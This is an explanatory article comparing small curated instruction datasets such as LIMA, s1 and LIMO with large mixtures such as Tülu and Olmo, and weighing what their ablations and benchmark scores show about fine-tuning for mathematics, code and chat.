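# Large mixed instruction datasets versus small curated sets on reasoning and coding benchmarks

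## How instruction datasets are built and how their effects are measured

An instruction dataset is a collection of requests paired with good responses. Developers train a language model on it so that the model answers people instead of continuing their text. The published datasets differ in size by a factor of more than two thousand. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 examples that they selected from web forums or wrote themselves. The Allen Institute for AI trains its open Tülu and Olmo models on mixtures of hundreds of thousands and, more recently, millions of examples. Both approaches produce a usable chat assistant. Researchers disagree about how much the extra examples help, especially in mathematics and programming, where a fluent answer can still be wrong.

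### From base model to assistant

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) needed roughly 56 days for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, including about 47 for pretraining and its extensions. In this phase, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or produce more questions in the same style, since both are plausible continuations of the text.

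Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on example responses. For a prompt *x* and a response made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and *p* for the probability that the model gives to each correct token, given the prompt and the response so far. The prompt's own tokens normally add nothing to the sum. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a token at 0.01 costs about 4.6, so training mostly changes the model where the example surprises it.

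How this loss is combined over several examples affects how much each example counts. Dividing the total loss by the total number of tokens weights every token equally, while averaging each example's loss first weights every example equally. A worked solution of 10,000 tokens has a hundred times the weight of a 100-token chat reply under the first rule and the same weight under the second. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) encountered this issue in *Tülu 3* when their models came out worse in one software framework than in another. They settled on a summed loss, which weights tokens equally, so the number of examples is a poor guide to how much each skill contributes to training.

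The examples themselves are simple. One chat prompt in the LIMA set is a request for an email inviting friends to a book club, and the response is a complete template with a subject line and gaps for the name and the date. A grade-school mathematics example can be as small as the problem with which Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, illustrate their definitions: "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?" A training response would show the working (3 + 2 = 5) and then state the answer, five. For code, a prompt might request a Python function that returns the largest even number in a list, with this as the response:

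```python
def largest_even(numbers):
    evens = [n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0]
    return max(evens) if evens else None
```

LIMA's training ends with SFT, while Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 go through two more stages. In preference training, developers train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Both projects use direct preference optimization (DPO) for this. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates answers and receives a reward when a program finds them correct. Olmo 3 also uses a language model as judge for some of the rewards. Because both stages change the same benchmark scores as SFT, only scores taken straight after SFT are useful for comparing SFT datasets. Lambert and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 76.2 on a grade-school mathematics test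 at the end of SFT and 87.6 in its final release.

### Assembling a dataset

Zhou and colleagues selected most of their examples from existing sources and wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They took 400 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange (half of them from its science and technology sites), 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 short pieces of fiction from Reddit and 50 items from an older collection of language tasks. For Stack Exchange, they kept only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and excluded any written in the first person. They wanted varied prompts but responses in a consistent style.

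To build the Tülu 3 instruction dataset, Lambert and colleagues first listed the skills they wanted the model to have: knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, code, precise instruction following, chat and safety. They then found where a model trained on their previous dataset lagged, and collected or generated data for each gap. Much of the new data came from a teacher model, a stronger model whose responses serve as training examples. To keep the teacher from repeating the same problem, they had GPT-4o write a problem to suit each of about 250,000 short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher. They also trained specialist models on one skill at a time to estimate how high each score could go, then combined the data into an instruction mixture that came as close to those scores as they could manage.

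For Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues had teacher models write long reasoning traces, which are responses that include thousands of tokens of working before the answer. For one large set of Python problems, they generated up to 16 responses per prompt and kept those that passed automatically generated test cases.

Two other reports by the same group give the sizes of the earlier mixtures. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) covers Tülu 2, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) covers OLMo 2, which reused the Tülu 3 recipe with small changes. The most recent entry comes from *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), which applied the Olmo 3 post-training recipe to a model with a different internal architecture, so the Olmo 3 rows are the best guide to the scale of that model's data.

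| SFT dataset | Year | Examples | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 2023 | 1,000 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Tülu 1 | 2023 | 490,445 | *Camels in a Changing Climate* |
| Tülu 2 | 2023 | 326,154 | *Camels in a Changing Climate* |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | 939,344 | Lambert and colleagues |
| OLMo 2, 7B and 13B models | 2025 | 939,104 | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B models | 2025 | 866,138 | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |
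| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2025 | 2,152,112 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32B | 2025 | 2,253,916 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 2025 | 2,268,468 | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo Hybrid, 7B | 2026 | Olmo 3 recipe | Merrill and colleagues |

Dataset size does not grow steadily from the first row to the last. Tülu 2 is a third smaller than Tülu 1 because the team cut back its largest sources and dropped one that had done badly in ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a recipe and measure the effect). The Olmo 3 counts also include repeated problems. Its largest source, with 752,997 mathematics examples, keeps up to 16 different solutions to each problem, which works out to roughly 47,000 distinct problems. SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than a base model, so its scores reflect both datasets.

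### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The argument for small datasets rests on Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis that a model acquires nearly all of its "knowledge and capabilities" in pretraining, and that alignment then trains it to answer people in a particular "subdistribution of formats", one of the many styles it has already picked up. They use "alignment" to mean everything after pretraining. They infer that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

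Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis is about where abilities come from, while its corollary is about how many examples suffice. People tend to conflate the two, but the corollary follows only if style is nearly all that remains to be learned. A base model might already have learned every piece of arithmetic it needs but combine the pieces reliably only after training on 50,000 worked solutions. Zhou and colleagues would then be right about the origin of the ability but wrong about the number of examples. Conversely, if 1,000 examples produce a pleasant conversationalist, that is decent evidence about conversation but little evidence about where mathematical skill comes from or whether more examples would add to it.

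Vergara-Browne and colleagues complain that the hypothesis's terms "knowledge" and "capabilities" and its phrase about formats have no precise meaning, and that critics have read it as predicting that scores should level off after very little training. Pretraining has also changed since 2023 and now includes some material that used to come later. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the last part of Olmo 3's base training, so an ability that was present "before SFT" may still come from instruction data.

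### The tests

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss is a poor guide to whether a dataset has worked, so researchers rely on separate benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues found that their model's responses kept improving while its predictions of held-out text got worse, so they chose checkpoints by hand.

Three of the benchmarks used in this literature cover mathematics. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH contains school competition problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and other subjects. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a much harder contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For code, HumanEval has 164 short Python functions to complete, which are checked with unit tests. LiveCodeBench collects newer programming contest problems and lists their dates, so testers can leave out any that a model might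 have seen in training.

MMLU tests factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPQA uses graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer by searching the web. TruthfulQA contains questions to which many people believe a false answer. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions that a program can check, such as writing a required number of paragraphs. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares each response with a reference model's response to the same prompt, and the second version corrects for response length.

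AlpacaEval reports a judged win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a person or a model prefers one system's response. The other nine benchmarks have answers that can be checked. Most of the original evidence for LIMA also comes from judged comparisons. Crowd workers saw two responses to each of 300 prompts and picked the better one or declared a tie, and Zhou and colleagues then repeated the comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge. The crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time and with GPT-4 78% of the time, so the judgments are far from arbitrary. But they measure what a reader likes, and Ettinger and colleagues note that model judges tend to prefer longer responses.

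The problem is worse with the scale Zhou and colleagues used in their experiments on dataset size, on which ChatGPT graded each response's helpfulness from 1 to 6. The top grade calls for headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and none of the six grade descriptions mentions correctness. A dataset could therefore double a model's accuracy in algebra without changing its grade.

Several of the checkable tests are old, and strong models now score near the maximum on them. In the comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, three open models of about 32 billion parameters score between 95.4 and 96.7 on MATH, so the test gives almost no indication of which is best. The same tests still show differences between datasets when the base model is fixed and modest in size. In an ablation by Lambert and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model scores 76.2 on GSM8K with the full Tülu 3 mixture and 64.1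 without its mathematics data.

Comparing scores from different reports takes more care. Lambert and colleagues count a HumanEval problem as solved if any of ten attempts passes, while Ettinger and colleagues report the success rate of a single attempt on the stricter HumanEval+ and allow responses eight times as long. Scores also vary by chance. Three Tülu 3 runs at 70 billion parameters that differed only in random seed averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 across the whole test suite, so a one-point gain from a single run at that size is weak evidence of a real improvement.

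A larger pool of training data is more likely to contain test questions, and this leakage would inflate the scores of large mixtures in particular. Lambert and colleagues looked for test questions in which more than half the tokens fall within eight-token sequences shared with a training prompt. Removing the matches with MATH eliminated 11.3% of one mathematics dataset. The Olmo 3 team used a version of the same filter. This method catches copied problems, including many where only the numbers differ, but will miss a thorough paraphrase.

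### Examples, coverage and updates

Suppose a team doubles its dataset and the MATH score rises. The number of unique examples has gone up, but two other things have probably gone up with it. One is skill coverage, or how fully the training examples represent the kinds of task in the test. The other is the number of times training adjusts the weights, which for *N* examples, *E* epochs (complete passes over the data) and batches of *B* examples is

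$$U = \frac{E \times N}{B}$$

Tülu 3 has 939 times as many examples as LIMA, but its training takes only about 31 times as many updates. Its two epochs at a batch size of 128 come to about 14,700 updates, while LIMA's 15 epochs at a batch size of 32 come to about 470. The two datasets also cover different subjects. By the counts in Lambert and colleagues, about 334,000 of the Tülu 3 prompts are for mathematics and another 142,000 are for code, while the closest material in LIMA is its 200 science and technology answers from Stack Exchange. Training data can also closely match a test. Lambert and colleagues generated nearly 30,000 examples from the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval uses. A high IFEval score after that training partly reflects the match, which is one reason they also built a second test with different constraints.

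The two models also have different base models and different sources of responses, so comparing their scores directly cannot isolate the effect of dataset size. Experiments within one project are better, though each design leaves some factors confounded. Lambert and colleagues trained on smaller samples of their mixture that kept the proportions of its parts. This preserves the balance of skills, but at a fixed number of epochs a smaller sample also means fewer updates. Ettinger and colleagues started from 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 from one further source at a time, which changes both coverage and quantity. In two other runs they replaced the code portion of the starting set with code from elsewhere, which comes closer to testing only the choice of examples. To isolate the effect of the number of unique examples, one would have to keep the balance of skills the same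 and train on the smaller set for more epochs, so that the number of updates also matched.

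## The case for small curated datasets

Supporters of small datasets see fine-tuning as elicitation, a way to select among things a base model can already do. During pretraining, the model processed helpful explanations, forum arguments, worked solutions and bare answer keys, and it can continue a question in any of these styles. A few hundred clean demonstrations make the helpful explanation its usual response. Because this changes how the model answers and not what it knows about any one subject, the effect should carry over to prompts unlike any in the training set.

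If a model only needs to learn a manner of answering from SFT, a bigger dataset might do harm. SFT trains the model to reproduce everything in its examples, including skipped steps and padding, and the loss gives careless and careful sentences the same weight. Sets of 100,000 examples tend to contain many careless sentences because hardly anyone reads them through. Inconsistent examples make the manner harder to learn, and additional good ones soon add nothing. On this view, a team should put its effort into choosing examples instead of collecting more.

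Some evidence supports the premise that the skill exists before fine-tuning. According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, base models can perform strongly as assistants with only examples in the prompt. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so fine-tuning cannot have created the ability. Only training runs can show how many fine-tuning examples it takes to make the ability reliable.

### LIMA's examples and comparisons

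Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on about 750,000 tokens. They took care to vary the examples. They sampled Stack Exchange communities fairly evenly so that the biggest would not dominate smaller ones such as English and cooking. Within each community, they took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. For wikiHow, they picked one of 19 categories and then an article within it. They wrote other responses themselves in a single tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it, because a consistent format seemed to improve the model in early experiments.

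Crowd workers rated LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43% of the test prompts and preferred GPT-4's on the other 57%. LIMA matched or beat Anthropic's Claude on 46% of prompts, Google's Bard on 58% and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, on 65%. This was a strong result for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples against commercial systems from April 2023, some of which may have been trained on millions of real user prompts.

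The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative about data, because Zhou and colleagues trained both models from the same LLaMA base. Alpaca's training set has 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, yet the crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA. The two sets differ in quality as well as size, so the result suggests that careful selection can outweigh a 52-fold difference in the number of examples.

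Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to new tasks. They graded 20 responses to prompts unlike anything in the training set and found 45% excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% in a general sample of 50. The samples are small, but the similarity is what we would expect if fine-tuning mainly elicits abilities the model already has.

The strongest evidence for the theory comes from an experiment that added only 30 examples. LIMA's training set contained no conversations, and in six of ten live test conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues and retrained from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves and tested only ten, but the change is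 probably too large for either limitation to matter much. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach conversation from nothing, so the model very probably had most of the ability already. In a similar experiment, six examples of structured documents were enough for the model to write a well-organised marketing plan, although its training data contained no marketing plans.

### Diversity, quality and quantity

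Zhou and colleagues switched to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA for their three ablations. They sampled five responses to each test prompt, had ChatGPT grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6, and averaged the grades.

| Property | Training sets compared | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers; 2,000 wikiHow articles | Stack Exchange significantly higher |
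| Quality | 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers; 2,000 unfiltered ones | Filtered answers about 0.5 points higher |
| Quantity | Filtered Stack Exchange sets, doubling in size up to 16-fold | No improvement |

The wikiHow prompts are the less diverse set because they are all "how to" questions. Zhou and colleagues concede that the two websites may also differ in other ways. The quality comparison is better controlled, since both sets come from the same site and are the same size.

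In the quantity experiment, every added example came from the same source and passed the same filters, so the larger sets contained more answers of a kind the model had already seen. Zhou and colleagues also kept the training settings fixed, including the number of epochs, so the larger sets should have brought more updates as well as more unique examples, but the grade did not change. This is strong evidence that the quality of chat responses, as judged by ChatGPT, saturates early. But the grades don't measure correctness, so the result is not evidence about mathematics or code.

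### LIMIT

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) addressed this gap by testing small and large datasets with both benchmarks and a judge. They trained two open base models from MosaicML, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's 1,000 examples and on MosaicML's own instruction set for each model. MosaicML's set had 59,300 examples for MPT-7B and 56,200 for MPT-30B. Both sets consist mostly of factual questions and short answers, and the MPT-30B set includes reading comprehension, GSM8K problems and competition mathematics.

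On a suite of 34 benchmarks, the LIMA models improved on their base models but did worse than the models trained on the company's data. The 7B model lagged in world knowledge, symbolic problem solving and reading comprehension, and the 30B model mainly in reading comprehension. To test whether LIMA's 1,000 examples were too few, Jha and colleagues trained models on random subsets of the company's data. They found that 5,000 examples matched the full set at 7B and 1,000 matched it at 30B. LIMA had fallen short because it contained too little of what the benchmarks tested.

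By contrast, when GPT-4 judged responses to LIMA's 300 test prompts, it chose the 30B LIMA model over the full company model 60.7% of the time, and over the model trained on 1,000 company examples 79.5% of the time. LIMA's responses tended to be longer and to use bullet points, which may have biased GPT-4's judgments.

Jha and colleagues then combined the small sets. At 30B, a model trained on 1,000 LIMA examples and 1,000 of the company's examples scored nearly as well on the benchmarks as one trained on the company's full set. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the combined model's answers over the LIMA model's 46.7% of the time. At 7B, the figure was 65.1% for a model trained on a combined set of 6,000 examples.

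*LIMIT* therefore supports the claim that a few thousand examples are enough, provided they cover the skills in the test, but not the claim that any 1,000 good examples will do. One of its judged results also favours larger sets. The model trained on the full company set won 39.3% of comparisons against the 30B LIMA model, while the model trained on a random subset of it won only 20.5%, so the other 55,200 examples seem to have helped.

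The study provides less evidence about reasoning and code. Its benchmarks mostly use multiple-choice or short-answer questions, and Jha and colleagues left out the suite's programming category. They also trained on each dataset only once because of the cost, so small differences could be due to chance.

### Competition mathematics in early 2025

Two teams soon applied the argument to competition mathematics, where researchers commonly trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. Both teams trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long reasoning traces. Alibaba had already instruction-tuned that model, whereas LIMA started from a base model.

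For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and solution for each. Removing failed requests and badly formatted items left 51,581. They selected 384 examples from sources they trusted, then dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They chose the rest of the 1,000 training examples by repeatedly picking a subject at random and drawing a question from it, favouring questions with longer traces. The final set spans 50 subjects, and training on it took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

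Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started from tens of millions of problems. They discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only the ones on which much stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, often failed. After balancing the subjects, they had 817 problems. Candidate solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several teacher models, including DeepSeek-R1. The researchers kept the solutions with correct answers and studied them together. They decided that good solutions spend more words on the hard steps, introduce ideas gradually and check intermediate results often, and they used rules and a language model to select for these qualities.

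The scores below are percentages of problems solved on AIME24 (the 30 problems from the 2024 contest) and MATH500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH).

| Model | Added examples | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in Ye and colleagues | None | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in Muennighoff and colleagues | None | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 |
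| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 |

Budget forcing controls how long the model reasons at test time. When the model is about to stop, the program blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. The two rows for the same Qwen model show different scores, so final scores are an unreliable way to rank LIMO and s1. Each team's gain over its own starting point is more useful, and both gains are large. At the time, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6 on AIME24 and 85.5 on MATH500.

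Ye and colleagues included past AIME problems in their candidate pool, so a newer contest is a useful check. On the project's page (GAIR-NLP, *LIMO*, 2025), they report 44.6% on AIME 2025 for the model trained on 817 examples. This is still a strong result for so little training. It is lower than the model's AIME 2024 score, though contests vary in difficulty. The team released a second version with 800 examples on 30 July 2025.

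Both teams also tested how much their selection mattered. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples picked at random from their pool, the model scored 36.7 on AIME24, compared with 50.0 for the chosen set. Selecting only for a spread of subjects gave 26.7, the same score as before training. But on MATH500, all of their 1,000-example sets gave scores between 90.4 and 93.0. One AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so the differences on that test are rough, but their direction fits the theory. Training on the full pool did about as well as training on the chosen 1,000.

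Ye and colleagues trained a model on the same 500 problems with different sets of solutions. Training on the best-organised solutions led to scores about 15 points higher on AIME24 and 12 points higher on MATH500 than training on the sketchiest. They then varied the difficulty of the problems, with DeepSeek-R1 writing the solutions. Training on 500 past AIME problems gave a score of 51.5% on AIME24, 16 points higher than training on the easiest set, which came from the two lowest levels of MATH. Even the easiest set doubled the model's starting score, to about 35%. Such easy problems can hardly teach the techniques that AIME requires, so the long, self-checking style of the solutions seems to have helped the model use mathematics it already had.

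It is less clear what counts as a clean demonstration. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the s1 solutions correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. This complicates the simple claim that noisy examples teach bad habits, and suggests that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its final answer. The choice of teacher model also matters. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a follow-up, s1.1, for which the team replaced the Gemini traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1. Muennighoff and colleagues say the resulting model is better, and 63.0% of the solutions in its data were correct.

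Ye and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that poor examples harm a model. After they trained their starting model on 100,000 conventional worked solutions, its average score over ten benchmarks fell from 49.9 to 32.3.

### Predictions and conditions

Muennighoff and colleagues explain their result much as LIMA does. They hypothesize that the model saw large amounts of reasoning in pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". If this is true of every skill, scores on GSM8K and HumanEval, like those for chat, should climb steeply over the first thousand or so examples and flatten soon after. Better pretraining would raise that plateau, but more examples of the same kind would not.

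Ye and colleagues also argue that harder tasks should not need more examples, writing that the threshold for eliciting reasoning "is not inherently bounded by the complexity of the target reasoning task". This bold claim is useful because experiments can prove it wrong. Zhou and colleagues claim less. Their evidence concerns chat, and they ran no mathematics or coding benchmarks. Jha and colleagues exclude teaching new knowledge from their claim and accept that more data is better for that purpose.

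The most important condition is the model's pretraining. Ye and colleagues think their result became possible only because developers had put far more mathematics into pretraining. They point out that Llama 2's training used 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3's used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. To test the idea, they trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME24 and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. The two models have the same architecture and size, so the examples alone cannot explain the newer model's scores. Pretraining is the most likely reason for the gap, but Qwen's developers had also instruction-tuned both models, and differences in that tuning may have contributed.

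Ye and colleagues add that the model needs room to reason. They allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response and would not expect the same gains from a model that had to answer briefly. Curation also takes work. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the mental effort of writing and choosing examples is hard to scale up, and selecting LIMO's 817 problems meant running several models over a very large pool. A small set reduces the compute needed for the final training run, but the resources spent on selection may offset some of that saving.

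In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude that reasoning SFT "appears to be less dependent on data quantity" than is usually assumed. They cite work in which fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough, and one extreme case in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. They also mention cases in which more SFT data made a model worse.

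LIMO and s1 are among the survey's main examples of small sets, so its conclusion relies partly on the same evidence. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that many findings about reasoning data are correlational, and they call for experiments that separate the effects of different factors. For instance, a set with longer traces may also have harder problems, a different teacher and more training tokens.

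## The case for large mixtures: the Tülu and Olmo ablations

LIMO and s1 each train a model for one kind of task. The Allen Institute for AI's assistants have to answer exam questions, do arithmetic, write code, follow strict formatting instructions and refuse dangerous requests, all with one set of weights. The simplest argument for a large mixture is that if each skill needs its own examples, and those examples do little for other skills, the total has to grow with the number of skills. For instance, covering 50 skills with 5,000 examples each would take 250,000 examples.

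Some supporters of large mixtures go further and claim that each skill keeps improving as more examples of it are added. Testing this claim requires varying the number of examples for a skill the mixture already covers. Removing all of a skill's data tests only whether coverage matters.

### Twelve datasets on one base model

The Tülu series began with *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), which compared twelve public instruction datasets by fine-tuning the same base model, LLaMA 13B, on each one separately. Every run used the same chat format and two epochs of training, so the runs differ mainly in their data.

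SuperNI, Flan V2 and CoT repackage existing language-processing tasks as instructions, and CoT adds worked reasoning written by people. Volunteers wrote Open Assistant from scratch, and company employees wrote Dolly the same way. OpenAI models generated all or most of Self-Instruct, Unnatural Instructions, Baize and the three Alpaca sets. ShareGPT consists of chatbot conversations that users chose to publish.

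In the table, BBH stands for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The HumanEval column shows the share of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts, and the AlpacaEval column shows the judged win rate against DaVinci003. The average also includes TyDi QA, a reading test in 11 languages.

| Training data | Examples | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Average |
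|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA 13B) | 0 | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 28.6 | – | – |
| SuperNI | 96,913 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 12.9 | 4.2 | 20.9 |
| CoT | 100,000 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 23.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| Flan V2 | 100,000 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 29.8 |
| Dolly | 15,011 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 31.0 | 13.7 | 30.5 |
| Open Assistant | 34,795 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 36.9 |
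| Self-Instruct | 82,439 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 21.8 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 68,478 | 46.4 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 23.9 | 8.4 | 26.9 |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 21.9 | 29.0 |
| Code-Alpaca | 20,022 | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 34.2 | 15.8 | 30.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 52,002 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 36.6 | 63.1 | 37.6 |
| Baize | 210,311 | 43.7 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 28.7 | 21.9 | 29.4 |
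| ShareGPT | 168,864 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Human-written mixture | about 250,000 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Full Tülu mixture | 490,445 | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 35.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

No single dataset is best on every evaluation. Flan V2 gives the best MMLU score, CoT scores far higher than the other eleven on GSM8K, and ShareGPT wins the most judged comparisons. The number of examples predicts very little about performance. Baize, the largest of the twelve, has a lower average score than Dolly, which is a fourteenth of its size.

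The Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca rows are close to a controlled experiment. Both datasets use the same prompts, but GPT4-Alpaca has new responses from GPT-4, so the number of examples is identical and only the teacher model differs. With GPT-4 as the teacher, GSM8K rises from 9.5 to 16.5, HumanEval rises from 29.9 to 36.6, and the judged win rate almost triples. A better teacher can therefore produce gains that could be mistaken for the effect of more data.

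Wang and colleagues built the full mixture by concatenating seven datasets: Flan V2, CoT, Dolly, Open Assistant, GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. Its average is the highest in the table, although it comes first on only two of the six tests, GSM8K and BBH. They scored GSM8K on a sample of 200 questions, so the mixture's half-point lead over the model trained on CoT alone is one question. On AlpacaEval, however, the mixture wins 56.5% of comparisons and the CoT model wins 6%. The coverage argument is most convincing here, because adding some 390,000 examples of other kinds to CoT did not lower the GSM8K score and made the model a usable assistant.

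Training on six of the twelve datasets lowered GSM8K below the base model's score, and training on SuperNI reduced BBH from 39.3 to 4.5. SuperNI's responses average 39 tokens, which leaves hardly any room for reasoning steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models forgot how to reason step by step because most of these datasets contain little such reasoning. A drop this steep looks to me more like a change in how the model answers than a loss of knowledge, which would fit Zhou and colleagues' theory. Their theory does less well at explaining the results for CoT, which raised GSM8K by 25 points but left the model nearly useless at chat.

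The mixture's advantage is also less secure at 65 billion parameters. The model trained only on ShareGPT matches the full mixture on GSM8K, at 59.0, and beats it on HumanEval, 56.2 to 49.4. The mixture still has the higher average, 56.7 to 56.3, but only because training on ShareGPT alone greatly lowers the score on TyDi QA, the multilingual benchmark. Without TyDi QA, the ShareGPT model's average is more than four points higher than the mixture's.

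Around the same time, Gudibande and colleagues argued that models trained on a proprietary system's outputs pick up its style but little of its substance. Wang and colleagues' models also failed to match the proprietary systems, but the differences between datasets were so large that they expected training on such outputs could bring significant gains if the data covered enough skills and domains. They warned against relying on judged win rates to measure those gains, since the win rates of their 13B models correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in the responses.

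### A smaller second mixture

Tülu 2 removed data as well as adding it. *Camels in a Changing Climate* halved the Flan V2 and CoT portions to 50,000 examples each, sampled 20,000 from GPT4-Alpaca, and dropped Dolly. It kept only the highest-rated path through each Open Assistant conversation, which left 7,708 examples. It added 30,000 examples from WizardLM, a set in which a model rewrites prompts to make them more complex, and 30,000 GPT-4 responses with explanations from Open-Orca. It also added 7,544 tasks on scientific papers and 140 handwritten answers about the model's identity.

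The Tülu 2 mixture also includes all of LIMA, as "a source of carefully curated data". The 1,030 examples match LIMA's original 1,000 plus the 30 dialogues that Zhou and colleagues added later. They make up only 0.3% of the mixture, so their effect on the scores can't be isolated.

With a third fewer examples than Tülu 1, the new mixture did better on average at every model size.

| Llama 2 model | Mixture | GSM8K | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Average of eight tests |
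|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Tülu 1 | 37.0 | 33.9 | 64.5 | 47.8 |
| 7B | Tülu 2 | 34.0 | 36.9 | 73.9 | 54.2 |
| 13B | Tülu 1 | 53.0 | 38.9 | 67.7 | 56.0 |
| 13B | Tülu 2 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 78.9 | 60.8 |
| 70B | Tülu 1 | 74.5 | 65.4 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| 70B | Tülu 2 | 73.0 | 68.5 | 86.6 | 72.4 |

The averages slightly overstate the improvement. At 7B, about two-thirds of the gain comes from one toxicity test, where the share of toxic responses fell from 39.9% to 7.0%. The team also raised the maximum length of a training example from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, and the Tülu 1 scores appear to come from models trained under the old limit, so the data selection may not account for the whole gain.

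GSM8K scores fell at all three sizes, which the team attributes to the smaller CoT portion, since that portion contains GSM8K's own training set. HumanEval scores rose at every size with the same 20,022 Code-Alpaca examples, so the improvement in code must have come from something else in the recipe. The drop in arithmetic fits both arguments for large mixtures. Halving the relevant examples lowered scores even though tens of thousands remained. With 200 test questions, though, only the seven-point fall at 13B is big enough to take seriously by itself.

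### Building the Tülu 3 mixture

The Tülu 3 SFT mixture is large, but Lambert and colleagues were selective in building it. They used about 4% of a pool of 23.3 million prompts. Most of the pool was a single mathematics collection, OpenMathInstruct 2, from which they took 50,000 of nearly 22 million prompts. They also left out some other public datasets in well-studied fields such as mathematics because these brought no further benefit in early experiments.

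Tülu 3 trained specialist models for individual skills, keeping the data mixture that scored best on each skill and ignoring scores on other skills. It then combined these mixtures, added and removed datasets to raise the scores that still lagged, and cut back any datasets that were disproportionately large.

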